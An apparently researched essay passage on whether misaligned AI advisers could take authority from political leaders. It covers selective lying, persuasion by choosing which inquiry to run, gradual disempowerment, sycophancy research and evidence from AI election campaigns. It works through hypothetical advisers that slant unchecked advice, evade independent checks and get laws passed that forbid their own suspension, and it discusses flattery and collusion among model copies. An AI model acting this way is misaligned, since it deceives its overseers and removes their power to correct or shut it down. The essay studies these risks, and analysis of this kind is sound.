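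Suppose instead that the leader catches a lie with probability *q*, and that an undiscovered lie does the adviser no harm. By lying now, the adviser then loses an expected *q* × 29.9 in future prospects, so it gains overall whenever *q* is below about 3.3%. Such an adviser would be honest wherever somebody might check and would slant its advice where nobody could, for instance in claims about what would have happened if the leader had chosen differently. The leader's records would make the adviser look perfect, because they would cover only the matters on which it had been honest.

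It is less clear whether trust earned on one subject carries over to another. In *AI as Strategist*, Gans compares AI and human strategists using a mathematical model of organisations. He assumes that AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles to gain credibility on matters of judgement. In the model, an AI needs less formal authority in the areas where it performs best, presumably because people follow it there anyway. If Gans's assumption is right, the politician would accept the AI's figures on the infrastructure bill but not its opinion of an old colleague's loyalty. Rushing's scenario requires trust to spread from the first kind of question to the second. People do sometimes extend trust like this, as when they listen respectfully to a famous physicist's views on politics, but Rushing offers no evidence that politicians would do it with an AI.

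### Winning approval without lying

An adviser can also get its way without lying, even if the leader knows exactly what it wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth and a judge who wants the right verdict. The same numbers apply equally to an adviser who wants a leader to approve every plan.

Suppose the leader approves a plan only if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be good. Before any inquiry, she and the adviser both put the chance at 30%, so she would refuse. The adviser must report the result of an inquiry honestly, but it chooses which experts to ask and which tests to run. It picks an inquiry that passes every good plan and three in seven bad ones. Out of 100 plans, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. The leader knows this, so she works out that a plan that passed is 50%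 likely to be good, and approves it. She therefore approves 60 plans in 100, although she knows that only 30 are good. If the inquiry had always revealed the truth, she would have approved only 30.

The inquiry does her no good. If she had refused every plan, she would have been right about the 70 bad ones. With the inquiry, she is still right 70 times, about the 30 good plans she approves and the 40 bad plans she refuses.

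No adviser could do better against a fully rational leader. Her beliefs after the inquiry must average to the 30% she started with, since otherwise she could predict how the evidence would change her belief and should have changed it already. She approves a plan only if her belief is at least 50%. If she approves a fraction *A* of plans, those plans contribute at least 0.5 × *A* to the average, so 0.5 × *A* can't be more than 0.3 and *A* can't be more than 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the adviser would gain no more from any other form of communication, including forms that allow it to lie.

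More generally, the highest approval rate an adviser can achieve is the leader's starting probability divided by the probability she requires. This makes large requests hard. Suppose a leader would give an AI permanent control of the grid only if she were 95% sure this was wise, and she starts out 5% sure. The adviser can then succeed at most 5.3% of the time. Breaking the request into small steps doesn't help, because her final belief, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal her starting belief whether there is one inquiry or a series. But the steps can change whether AI control is wise. Once she has closed the manual control rooms, permanent AI control may really be the safer choice, and the adviser no longer has to make her believe anything false.

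A leader's caution limits how much an adviser can gain from persuasion but doesn't eliminate the gain. Matthew Robertson studied a version in which the judge minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. He found that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even if she is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion. That condition is important because if the leader needs to be 60% sure and the adviser designs an inquiry that leaves her at 50%, she approves nothing. An AI that had read years of her correspondence would be unlikely to misjudge her so badly.

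A second opinion helps less than one might expect. Suppose an independent office catches half of the bad plans that pass the adviser's inquiry and never rejects a good one. An adviser who knows this can design a laxer inquiry that passes 60 bad plans instead of 30. The office catches 30 of them, so the leader still approves 60 plans, half of them bad. Approvals start to fall only when the office catches more than four-sevenths of the bad plans. If it catches 90%, the leader approves at most 37 plans, of which 7 are bad. An independent check therefore has to be very good, or at least hard for the adviser to predict.

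These results depend on three strong assumptions: the leader and the adviser start with the same beliefs, the adviser commits to an inquiry before it knows the result, and it can't distort the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that the last two are often reasonable. Medical researchers, for example, must register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients if they want a major journal to consider it. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the adviser may hide some results without changing the outcome, provided the leader can verify whatever it does report.

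According to Kamenica's (2019) review of this research, the model also requires a leader who understands how the information arises and reacts to it rationally, which is a demanding assumption for a busy minister. In a forum post called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggested applying the model to persuasive AI. One objection in the discussion was that in most cases it is practically impossible even to define the set of possible states of the world.

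A leader who misunderstands the inquiry has much less protection. If she takes it for a complete investigation, she will approve every plan that passes, and the adviser can get all 100 approved. She would have to be very trusting, since a test that no plan ever fails should make her suspicious. The 60% ceiling therefore applies only to a leader who stays alert to how the adviser selects its evidence. Ten years of good advice, which Sobel's model predicts, would make her less likely to do so.

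### How AI advisers would differ from human ones

The main criticism of Rushing's post came from a commenter who expected AI systems to be in much the same position as technical advisers. Leaders have always had advisers who knew more than they did and wanted something slightly different. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases. They have quite a bit of influence, but the commenter wouldn't call them extremely persuasive. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, and democracies have survived it. The commenter also suspected that developers would not let their AIs speak freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

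The commenter, who claimed only low confidence, made an exception for a world so strange that leaders could not understand events even with advisers arguing against each other, and where the simple default choices might be catastrophic. Leaders would then have to defer to advisers on a massive scale, but the commenter considered this a problem of making advisers trustworthy, not of persuasion.

Rushing replied that he had in mind systems at least as good as the best humans at persuasion and decision-making, though their persuasive skill might not need to be that good. Most of their influence would come from visible success and control over what people see. He pictured one system acting as both an executive assistant and an extremely competent adviser. He guessed that misaligned human advisers had done limited harm because they had found it difficult to influence many other decision-makers,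 and because leaders had still done nearly all the important thinking about whether the advisers were right and what they stood to gain. He expected strong AI to change both conditions. He had no strong view on whether developers could control what their systems said.

His point about influencing many decision-makers is the stronger of the two. Suppose twenty ministries each have a human adviser with an independent 10% chance of favouring the same bad policy. The chance that most of them favour it is less than one in a million. If all twenty ministries use the same AI model, the chance could be as high as 10%. Human advisers aren't really independent, and they have been wrong together. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American and British intelligence agencies both told their governments that the country had weapons of mass destruction. But copies of one model would have a more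 uniform bias than the members of any profession, and they could also work together on a plan. Rushing suggests that governments avoid giving the copies a large shared memory, which would make a joint plan harder but leave the common bias in place.

His claim that leaders did nearly all the important thinking is doubtful. In Aghion and Tirole's example, a president with an entirely human staff controls few decisions. If leaders have long approved most things without much thought, their own judgement probably didn't protect democracies from biased advisers. More likely, democracies were protected because leaders had many advisers with differing views and could dismiss any of them. This is somewhat reassuring, because even if ministers deferred to AI systems on most questions, a government could keep several unrelated systems and the ability to replace each one. It would be less reassuring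 if the systems colluded, as Rushing assumes they might.

The critic's historical argument also has a gap. Democracies have survived advisers who were expert in one field and ordinary in the rest, but that is weak evidence about an adviser who is better than everyone else in government at everything, which no democracy has had. The critic largely accepted this in a final response, saying that Rushing was thinking of somewhat smarter systems than the critic usually considered, and that the temptation to defer to those systems on every question of strategy would probably be large. The remaining disagreement between the two was mostly about what to call the problem.

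Whether the danger is called persuasion or deference affects what people would test for. If the danger is persuasive skill, developers can have a system argue with volunteers and measure how many change their minds. A system that relied on deference could make ordinary arguments, do poorly on that test, and still run a ministry. To detect that danger, someone would have to count how often officials check the system's advice and how often they overrule it.

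"Deference" is also too broad a name, because it covers dangers that involve no plot by an AI. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes people deferring to assistants whose makers sell control over the assistants' biases to the highest bidder. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the bigger risks may arise after people have solved alignment in some narrow sense. An honest but mistaken adviser could do great harm to a leader who never checks its work, but it wouldn't time its errors deliberately, as a plotting AI could.

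## The view that authority can drift to AI systems without a plot

Suppose the energy minister's AI adviser has no hidden goals. It forecasts shortages, drafts tenders and balances the grid as well as it can, and it has no plans for its own future. The minister might still argue in cabinet for the law that forbids ministers to suspend it. Neighbouring countries already run their grids this way and sell power more cheaply, her own engineers have retired, and every report she receives supports her position.

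Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this kind of process gradual disempowerment. They argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long series of small improvements in AI, without any system abruptly seizing power.

### Why a state might need its people less

Governments serve their citizens partly because voters and courts make them, and partly because they need citizens' help to run the country. Even a dictator needs workers to tax, clerks to process his orders and soldiers to report for duty. Kulveit and colleagues argue that both sources of citizens' influence weaken as AI takes over human labour and thinking.

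A hypothetical example shows how this might happen. If taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's income, a strike by half the workforce costs the government 30% of its income, and it will probably negotiate. If AI companies later supply most of the revenue and taxes on wages only 5%, the same strike costs the government 2.5%. A government whose ports and police also run on AI could then wait for the strikers to give up.

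Oil states are a partial precedent. A ruler whose income comes from oil can do without much of what his subjects produce, and many such rulers have allowed little democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so people who lose economic leverage may keep other kinds of influence.

Leaders would come to rely on AI too. In a passage the researcher Tom Davidson quotes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper describes politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. These politicians keep their formal authority, but human decision-making comes to look like an inefficiency or a security risk. This could happen without any government wanting it. If one country's defence ministry uses AI to approve in minutes what takes its rival a week, the rival has good reason to copy it, and then other countries do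 too.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compares leaders to kings and asks how monarchs who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. The British monarchy shows that formal authority can outlive real authority for centuries. Britain's tax authority still collects customs in the King's name, although he has no say in the rates. But organised opponents took much of the English kings' real authority by force, rather than gaining it through drift. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and Parliament's supporters beheaded him, and James II fled after an invasion.

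### How flattery could harden a leader's views

Sycophancy is an AI assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy. It can arise without anyone intending it when developers train an assistant on human ratings. They usually train a second model to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the assistant's reward. If people rate agreement highly, the assistant learns to agree.

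A prime minister might tell her AI assistant that parliament's energy committee wastes her time. The assistant replies that many reformers have faced the same obstacle, and drafts a note on shortening the hearings. A month later, she asks whether the country needs the committee at all, and the assistant finds examples of countries that manage without one. At first she wanted quicker decisions, but by the end of the year she wants decisions that no committee can delay. Nobody chose that aim for her, and the assistant would have agreed just as readily with a prime minister who valued committees.

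This can happen even to a leader who is neither vain nor careless. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a user with no bias towards her own opinion. She tells a chatbot which hypothesis she favours and asks for evidence. An honest chatbot would draw its evidence from the world regardless of her opinion, but a flattering one gives her the kind of evidence she would see if she were right. She updates her beliefs correctly by the rules of probability, except that she mistakes this evidence for an honest sample.

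Suppose two ministers ask a chatbot about a price cap on electricity. The first is 60% confident that the cap will work, the second is 40% confident, and each tells the chatbot which way he leans. A typical report is favourable 70% of the time if the cap works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. After ten reports, the first minister has typically seen seven favourable reports and three unfavourable ones. Each favourable report multiplies his odds by 7/3 and each unfavourable one divides them by the same amount, so his odds have risen by a factor of about 30 and he is 98% confident. The second minister has seen the reverse and is 2% confident. Each would end up with the same confidence whether or not the cap works. If many ministers stated their leanings in proportion to the initial odds, their average confidence wouldn't change, because the flattery makes each minister more certain without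 giving him any information about the cap.

The example also shows a weakness in the idea that AI could gain power through flattery. Flattery strengthens a leader's existing leanings, so a minister who distrusted AI would come to distrust it more. It would help AI systems gain authority only if leaders were already inclined to trust AI, or if they came to prefer an agreeable assistant to human advisers who argued with them. Competition might bring about the first of these, since leaders who relied on AI might do better than those who didn't.

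Knowing about the flattery isn't a complete defence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who suspects the chatbot of flattering her. She estimates how often it does so while updating her views on the question itself, and she can still become confident of something false. If the chatbot flatters too much, however, she quickly notices and grows sceptical. Training that rewards approval might therefore favour flattery too mild to notice.

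Some people also like flattery even when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT. About 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 1.3% included complaints that it had damaged trust. People who post about a chatbot are an unusual group, so these figures are weak evidence about users in general.

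*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which outside evidence can reverse a false belief if it is strong enough to overcome the chatbot's feedback. Blackouts and lost elections do give leaders such evidence, but the prime minister might receive it after she had abolished the committee.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

These models show what could happen under their assumptions. The largest body of evidence on what does happen comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The users were ordinary people, not a sample of leaders. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, had helped to write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

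The researchers consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could lead her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she could know the facts and what she values, but run short of time and submit an AI-written public comment that misstates her position.

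A transcript rarely shows what a user truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rating might be severe if the chatbot confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot (beliefs), if the user trusted only the chatbot's ethical guidance (values), or if the user left many decisions in different parts of life to the chatbot (actions).

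Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. The rate of moderate or severe cases was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and below 1% in software development. It was about 3% in legal and government matters, though this category presumably includes many more private individuals with legal problems than government officials.

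The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found such signs for beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and for actions in about 1 in 5,600. They found none for values in this sample, so the evidence is weakest for changes in what people want, which matter most here. The true rates may be higher, because people don't always notice when their values shift or report it to a chatbot.

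Several findings fit the idea of an unplanned loop. In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the most common mechanism was the AI agreeing with what users already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated, while those about values and actions mostly stayed level. Users typically asked for the verdicts and scripts they received. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, because users also hand over their judgement voluntarily.

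In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. This suggests that training on raw approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard model that predicts ratings. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers the model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers were before selection. It is therefore less certain that training on approval leads to flattery than the users' ratings alone would suggest.

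The study has other limits. It covers one company's assistant, and it treats each conversation separately, so it can't show a person's views hardening over months. The AI's severity ratings came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. In conversations that users had rated, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the AI, the users or the users' rating habits had changed.

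Sharma and colleagues connect these personal cases to politics through competition. They expect that, before AI systems work independently, teams of people and AI assistants will outperform people working alone. If such teams win contracts or elections while expressing their members' values less faithfully, important work will drift away from human values even though a person approves all of it. The conversations do not test this prediction.

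### If the adviser's goals were good

The two accounts differ most clearly over what would happen with a better adviser. If the minister's adviser is scheming, replacing it with one with good goals removes the danger. The new adviser would tell her that the clause forbidding suspension was a bad idea, and would give up its powers if she asked.

On the drift account, whether a good AI adviser would prevent the drift depends on what "good" means. An adviser that faithfully did what the energy ministry wanted would help it cut staff, outdo its rivals and avoid delays, all of which lead to the same law. An adviser that cared about humanity's long-term interests, and could act on them wisely, might warn everyone in time. Defenders of the drift account accept that it is much weaker if advisers are that good, but they are worried about systems that do what their developers or institutions ask.

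It also matters whom a government's AI obeys. If it serves the state in general, the humans in office may end up approving whatever the state's procedures produce, whereas an AI that serves the president personally keeps him in control while everyone else loses power to him. Davidson uses a similar distinction to argue against the drift account, saying that its convincing versions depend either on misaligned AI or on power concentrating among a few people. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment has been technically solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake.

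The remedies differ too. Against a schemer, developers would look for hidden goals, limit what the system could access and be ready to replace it. Replacing the system would not stop drift, because the next one would face the same incentives. To address drift, governments would need to agree with their rivals on which decisions people must keep, and find ways for citizens to keep some leverage when nobody needs their labour. Developers would need to train assistants on how users judge the advice a year later as well as on how they liked it at the time. A ban on giving AI systems powers that people could not take back would help in either case. It is probably the remedy to start with, since a government may not know which process it faces.

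### Whether people could correct the drift

Davidson also objects that a slow problem leaves time to respond. A coup might be over before anyone understood it, but gradual disempowerment would unfold in public, where people could study it and use powerful AI to help fix it. He suggests leaving most of the work until then, when people would understand the problem much better. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. With millions of AI systems working on the misalignment at more than a hundred times human speed, either they would fix it or something would be so wrong with them that the older worry about power-seeking would return. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios it examines also assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

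Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people running the main countries and companies could all lose power. Truthful AI advisers would warn them, and the leaders deal with each other repeatedly, so they could agree to hold back.

An example with invented numbers shows when such an agreement would last. Suppose two rival governments each gain 3 a year while both keep people in charge. If only one hands its decisions to AI, it gains 5 that year and the other gains nothing. If both do, each gains 1 a year. Each will also hand over permanently once the other has done so. The agreement then holds if leaders value next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. But the government that hands over first might turn its one-year head start into a permanent lead and keep gaining 5 a year. If leaders value each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's, the agreement fails when the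 chance of a permanent lead is above about 44%. It also fails if a leader expects to lose office soon and cares little about what follows.

The paper's replies raised three related problems. One was that there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperating, so the parties may fail to agree even if they all see the danger. Another was that a leader might knowingly accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then does as it pleases. Each leader who took the bargain would put pressure on the others to do the same, because they would need power in the short term to have any later. The third was that present leaders often choose bad advisers when better ones are available, so a truthful AI would help only leaders who wanted to hear from it.

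These replies show that people could notice the drift and still fail to stop it, but not that they would fail. Governments have agreed to limit nuclear weapons and to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though both agreements required sacrifices from those who signed. Much depends on how hard each step is to reverse. In the first year, the energy minister could suspend her AI adviser and accept somewhat higher bills, but she would have little reason to. Ten years later, she might have a very good reason to suspend it but no engineers who could run the grid without it.

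## The view that leaders and institutions would resist

The energy minister in the story meets little resistance. In seven years, no newspaper asks who drafts her tenders, no union strikes over the lost engineering jobs, and the opposition lets parliament pass a law that forbids ministers to suspend a machine. Sceptics think the story works only because it leaves these people out. They also doubt that the minister would be so easy to persuade.

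### Persuading people against their own interests

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think discussions of persuasive AI often neglect self-interest. In many tests, volunteers only say whether they believe a claim after talking to the AI, and they risk nothing by agreeing. In others, they give up a small bonus to charity, as people often do without any AI. Such tests are weak evidence of whether an AI could get somebody to do something dangerous.

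Later experiments count against this prediction but don't refute it. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that chatbots have beaten experienced campaigners at persuading people to give money, which he had not expected. But the money went to charity, and few donors would say they had acted against their own interests.

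The prediction could be right and the minister's country could still be at risk, because her adviser rarely recommends anything that hurts her. Cheap electricity helps her win elections. The law against suspending the system gives away power, but mostly her successors' power, and she may have retired before anyone needs it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for leaders who would lose power themselves, such as a dictator who plans to rule for life.

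The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to expect resistance. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us believe. They compare what they hear with what they already think, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker knows the subject and has a reason to be honest. Mercier calls this open vigilance, and argues that most propaganda and advertising fails because of it. He also argues that people who are too tired or distracted to make these checks tend to reject new claims. If so, an AI couldn't make a minister gullible by overloading her with paperwork, though it might still get her signature, since overloaded superiors often approve what their subordinates propose.

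However, the vigilance Mercier describes leaves people open to what others tell them, because they need to learn from others. The checks that lead them to reject a stranger's claims also lead them to accept claims from someone who has usually been right. The minister's AI adviser has a six-year record, and its arguments mostly fit what she already knows. She might still doubt its motives, but she has little evidence about them. With a human adviser, she could consider his salary, his party and the job he wanted next.

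### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

If AI is already extremely persuasive, it should be changing minds outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of this and found almost none. His main example is the November 2026 US midterm elections.

Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in 2026, according to researchers at Wesleyan University. The same researchers found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 elections, NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports. More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one ad in which a Democratic Senate candidate and his allies, dressed in ancient Greek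 armour, plot inside a Trojan horse. A Democratic strategist thought many of the ads failed because they were absurd, and a Republican strategist couldn't recall a memorable one.

These are opinions, and nobody quoted in the article had measured the ads' effects. A candidate who lost might have lost by more without the ads. The ads are also poor evidence of how well AI can persuade, since human consultants presumably chose most of the messages and used AI to make the pictures.

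Tadepalli tries to use the polls to make up for the lack of measurement. He argues that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, because their side bought most of the ads. They did worse. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compared polls with results in 27 races for governor or senator and found that the polls had understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 points on average.

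This inference is weaker than it looks. A poll already reflects any ad that worked before the poll was taken, so the comparison could reveal only a late swing. Pew considered it far too early to explain the error. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames most of it on pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. He thinks high-quality polls reached a representative set of people, but pollsters misjudged which of them would turn out. An error of that kind isn't evidence about whether ads changed anyone's mind.

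The polls would also have missed an effect of ordinary size. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that traditional campaigning costs about $100 for each voter it persuades. The Republican side spent roughly $150 million more on AI ads than everyone else. At that rate, the extra spending would have persuaded 1.5 million people, or 1.25% of an electorate of 120 million. Even if all of them had switched parties, the margin would have moved by 2.5 points, which is less than the typical polling error since 1998, which Morris puts at 2.8 points. The polls are therefore evidence against a huge late effect, but they can't show whether the ads worked as well as traditional campaigning or had no effect.

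### Text messages that few people answered

Chatbots that text voters are a better test, because they hold the kind of conversation that has persuaded people in experiments. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, used one even though he described himself as fairly opposed to AI. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

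Tadepalli cites this figure and adds that only 10–20% of those who responded to this campaign stayed for an hour or more. But CBS News attributes the 10–20% figure to Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells such chatbots, and he was speaking about people who reply in general. Tadepalli also concludes that the texts didn't work, but the article supports only the claim that most people ignored them. It appeared before the election and doesn't report whether the chatbot changed anyone's vote.

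The sellers' own figures also call for caution. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Santalucia's firm put the response rate at 5–10%, but it had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1% per text. Some of the difference might come from sending several texts to the same person.

Even a persuasive chatbot changes few votes if few people reply to it. David Rand, a senior author of two large experiments on chatbots and voters, says in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one American participant in 25 switched the candidate they said they would vote for. He cautions that intentions aren't votes. If Parsi's chatbot had been just as effective and every switch had lasted until election day, its 23,000 texts and the 400 conversations they led to would have gained him 16 votes, or 400 if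 it had persuaded everyone it talked to.

Campaigns ran into the same problem two years earlier. In DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, an Ohio candidate describes an AI program that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice that introduced itself as an AI volunteer.

Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Chen and colleagues' estimate fits this. They put the cost of using a chatbot at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people. That is a useful saving on the comparison figure of $100, but far smaller than one might expect when the chatbot itself costs almost nothing to run.

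### Covert influence operations

Governments that use fake accounts to influence the public abroad have fewer scruples than most campaigns, and some have been using AI for years. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, published in 2024, described five that had used its models. The report rated them on the Breakout Scale, which measures, from 1 to 6, how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. As Tadepalli points out, none scored above 2. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

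Tadepalli's other example is several hundred fake accounts that argued for letting the chip maker Nvidia sell to China. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found them. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but he bases this on his impression of such posts and gives no measurement.

OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, so any that persuaded people without attracting suspicion would be missing, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's. Still, these operators had money, patience and no obligation to tell the truth, so their failure is reasonable evidence that a stranger doesn't gain influence over the public just by having an AI that writes well.

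### An adviser whom the leader has invited in

The minister's adviser isn't a stranger. She asks it questions all day, so it has no need to compete for her attention.

Tadepalli thinks persuasion is unusually easy in experiments because participants choose to pay attention, sit through long conversations full of information, trust the AI by default and probably don't hold their views very strongly. Much of this also describes a ministerial briefing. The minister has called the meeting, reads long documents as part of her job, and trusts the AI adviser because of its record. On many technical questions, such as how to word a tender, she has no firm view. In these respects, the experiments are closer to her situation than the election is. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli, who limits his conclusion to political messages and social media, but his evidence doesn't show that an AI adviser would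 fail to persuade her.

Voters also treat advice they ask for differently from unsolicited messages. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. Yet one in five voters planned to use it to research a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary. Political groups have begun tracking what chatbots say about candidates and advising campaigns on how to influence it. The survey suggests that people will consult an AI regularly without trusting it very much, though it doesn't show that the answers changed any votes.

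Simon's point that existing views are hard to change still applies. A minister who has promised for twenty years to keep the grid under human control would be hard to persuade otherwise, even in a meeting she had called herself. An adviser would do better to start with questions she had never thought about.

### Rivals, courts and successors

Persuading the minister also does not persuade the other politicians who will judge her plans. They have not spent six years with her adviser, and they all have reasons to look for faults. The finance minister wants part of her budget, the opposition wants her job, and her successor will want to show that things have improved.

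South Korea's institutions removed a president over her reliance on a human adviser. President Park Geun-hye relied on an old friend, Choi Soon-sil, who held no office but edited her speeches and used the connection to get money from large companies. In October 2016, a broadcaster reported that it had found drafts of the speeches on a tablet computer. Parliament impeached Park in December, the Constitutional Court removed her the following March, and Choi went to prison. Parliament and the court could act without convincing Park that she had trusted the wrong person.

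The case is less reassuring about timing, because Park had been president for more than three and a half years before the story broke. Reporters exposed her by finding evidence of something plainly improper, but the energy minister's adviser takes no money and holds its position openly. Courts would also struggle to help, because judges mostly ask whether a decision was lawful, and a takeover by persuasion works through lawful decisions. Judges could stop it only if the constitution limited which powers a parliament may hand over. Political rivals are more useful because they can oppose a law simply because they think it is a bad idea.

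Successors can also repeal the law. If each new government has a 30% chance of repealing it, the chance that it survives five changes of government is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But later governments will find repeal harder if the engineers keep retiring. Suppose the chance of repeal halves each time, from 30% to 15%, then 7.5% and so on. The law then has about a 52% chance of surviving five changes of government. With more changes, that chance levels off at about 51%, because nearly all the chance of repeal comes from the first two or three successors.

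An AI could try to weaken these barriers by persuading the rivals too, much as it tries to persuade the politician's staff in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*.

Rivals would be harder to win over than allies, though, because they want to disagree. An opposition leader who asked her own AI for the best arguments against the grid law would expect a long list. If it gave her three weak ones, she might well ask a competitor's system or a retired engineer. The AI could avoid suspicion by giving her good arguments, but she would then use them in parliament. Divided authority is therefore a serious obstacle as long as the people who share it get advice from different sources, but a much smaller one if every system they could turn to is misaligned and working with the others.

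### Where one person decides

A dictator has no opposition leader to worry about, and his courts do as he tells them. The career of the biologist Trofim Lysenko shows how much influence an adviser can gain under these conditions. He claimed, wrongly, that crops inherit characteristics their parent plants acquired from the environment, and he promised Stalin better harvests. Scientists who objected put themselves in great danger. The police arrested the leading Soviet geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison. In 1948, with Stalin's support, Lysenko had genetics suppressed throughout the country. Khrushchev came to favour him too, so Lysenko remained influential after Stalin's death and lost his institute only in 1965.

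In a democracy, rival scientists could have taken their case to the newspapers or another political party. Lysenko only had to satisfy one Soviet leader at a time, and he did so with bad science. An AI system that gave excellent advice could presumably satisfy a leader more easily.

But Lysenko never gained any power over Stalin, who could have dismissed him at any time. The case shows that a dictator can believe an adviser's falsehoods for years, not that he would give up the power to remove that adviser. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about self-interest applies more strongly to a dictator than to the minister. She gives away power that she would soon have lost anyway, while a dictator gives away his own and may be killed if he loses it. He is likely to examine any proposal that limits his control far more carefully than one about growing wheat.

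A dictator's generals and police chiefs may also remove him if they think someone else controls him, unless AI systems have taken over the work of the army and police. He might welcome such systems because they would make a coup less likely. He would be giving the AI control of his security forces to protect his own power, and his AI adviser would only have to agree with him.

Some companies concentrate authority almost as much. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so the other shareholders can't outvote him. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but it took him back within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. That episode shows that a board may be unable to use its formal authority, but also that employees can hold a good deal of real authority while the company still needs them.

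Governments can overrule a company, but they usually act more slowly than the company does. If the head of an AI company released a system because of a false safety report, a regulator might discover the problem six months later and order the company to withdraw the system. That order would help only if the company were still able to withdraw it.

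## How persuasive AI systems are, and how persuasive they would need to be

An AI system would need far more skill to win over every leader it talked to than to influence a busy minister who had stopped checking its reports. Most experiments on AI persuasion instead measure how much a stranger's messages change a volunteer's opinion in a few minutes. On that narrow task, AI systems now beat the best people researchers have put against them.

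### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers published their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Most of them worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

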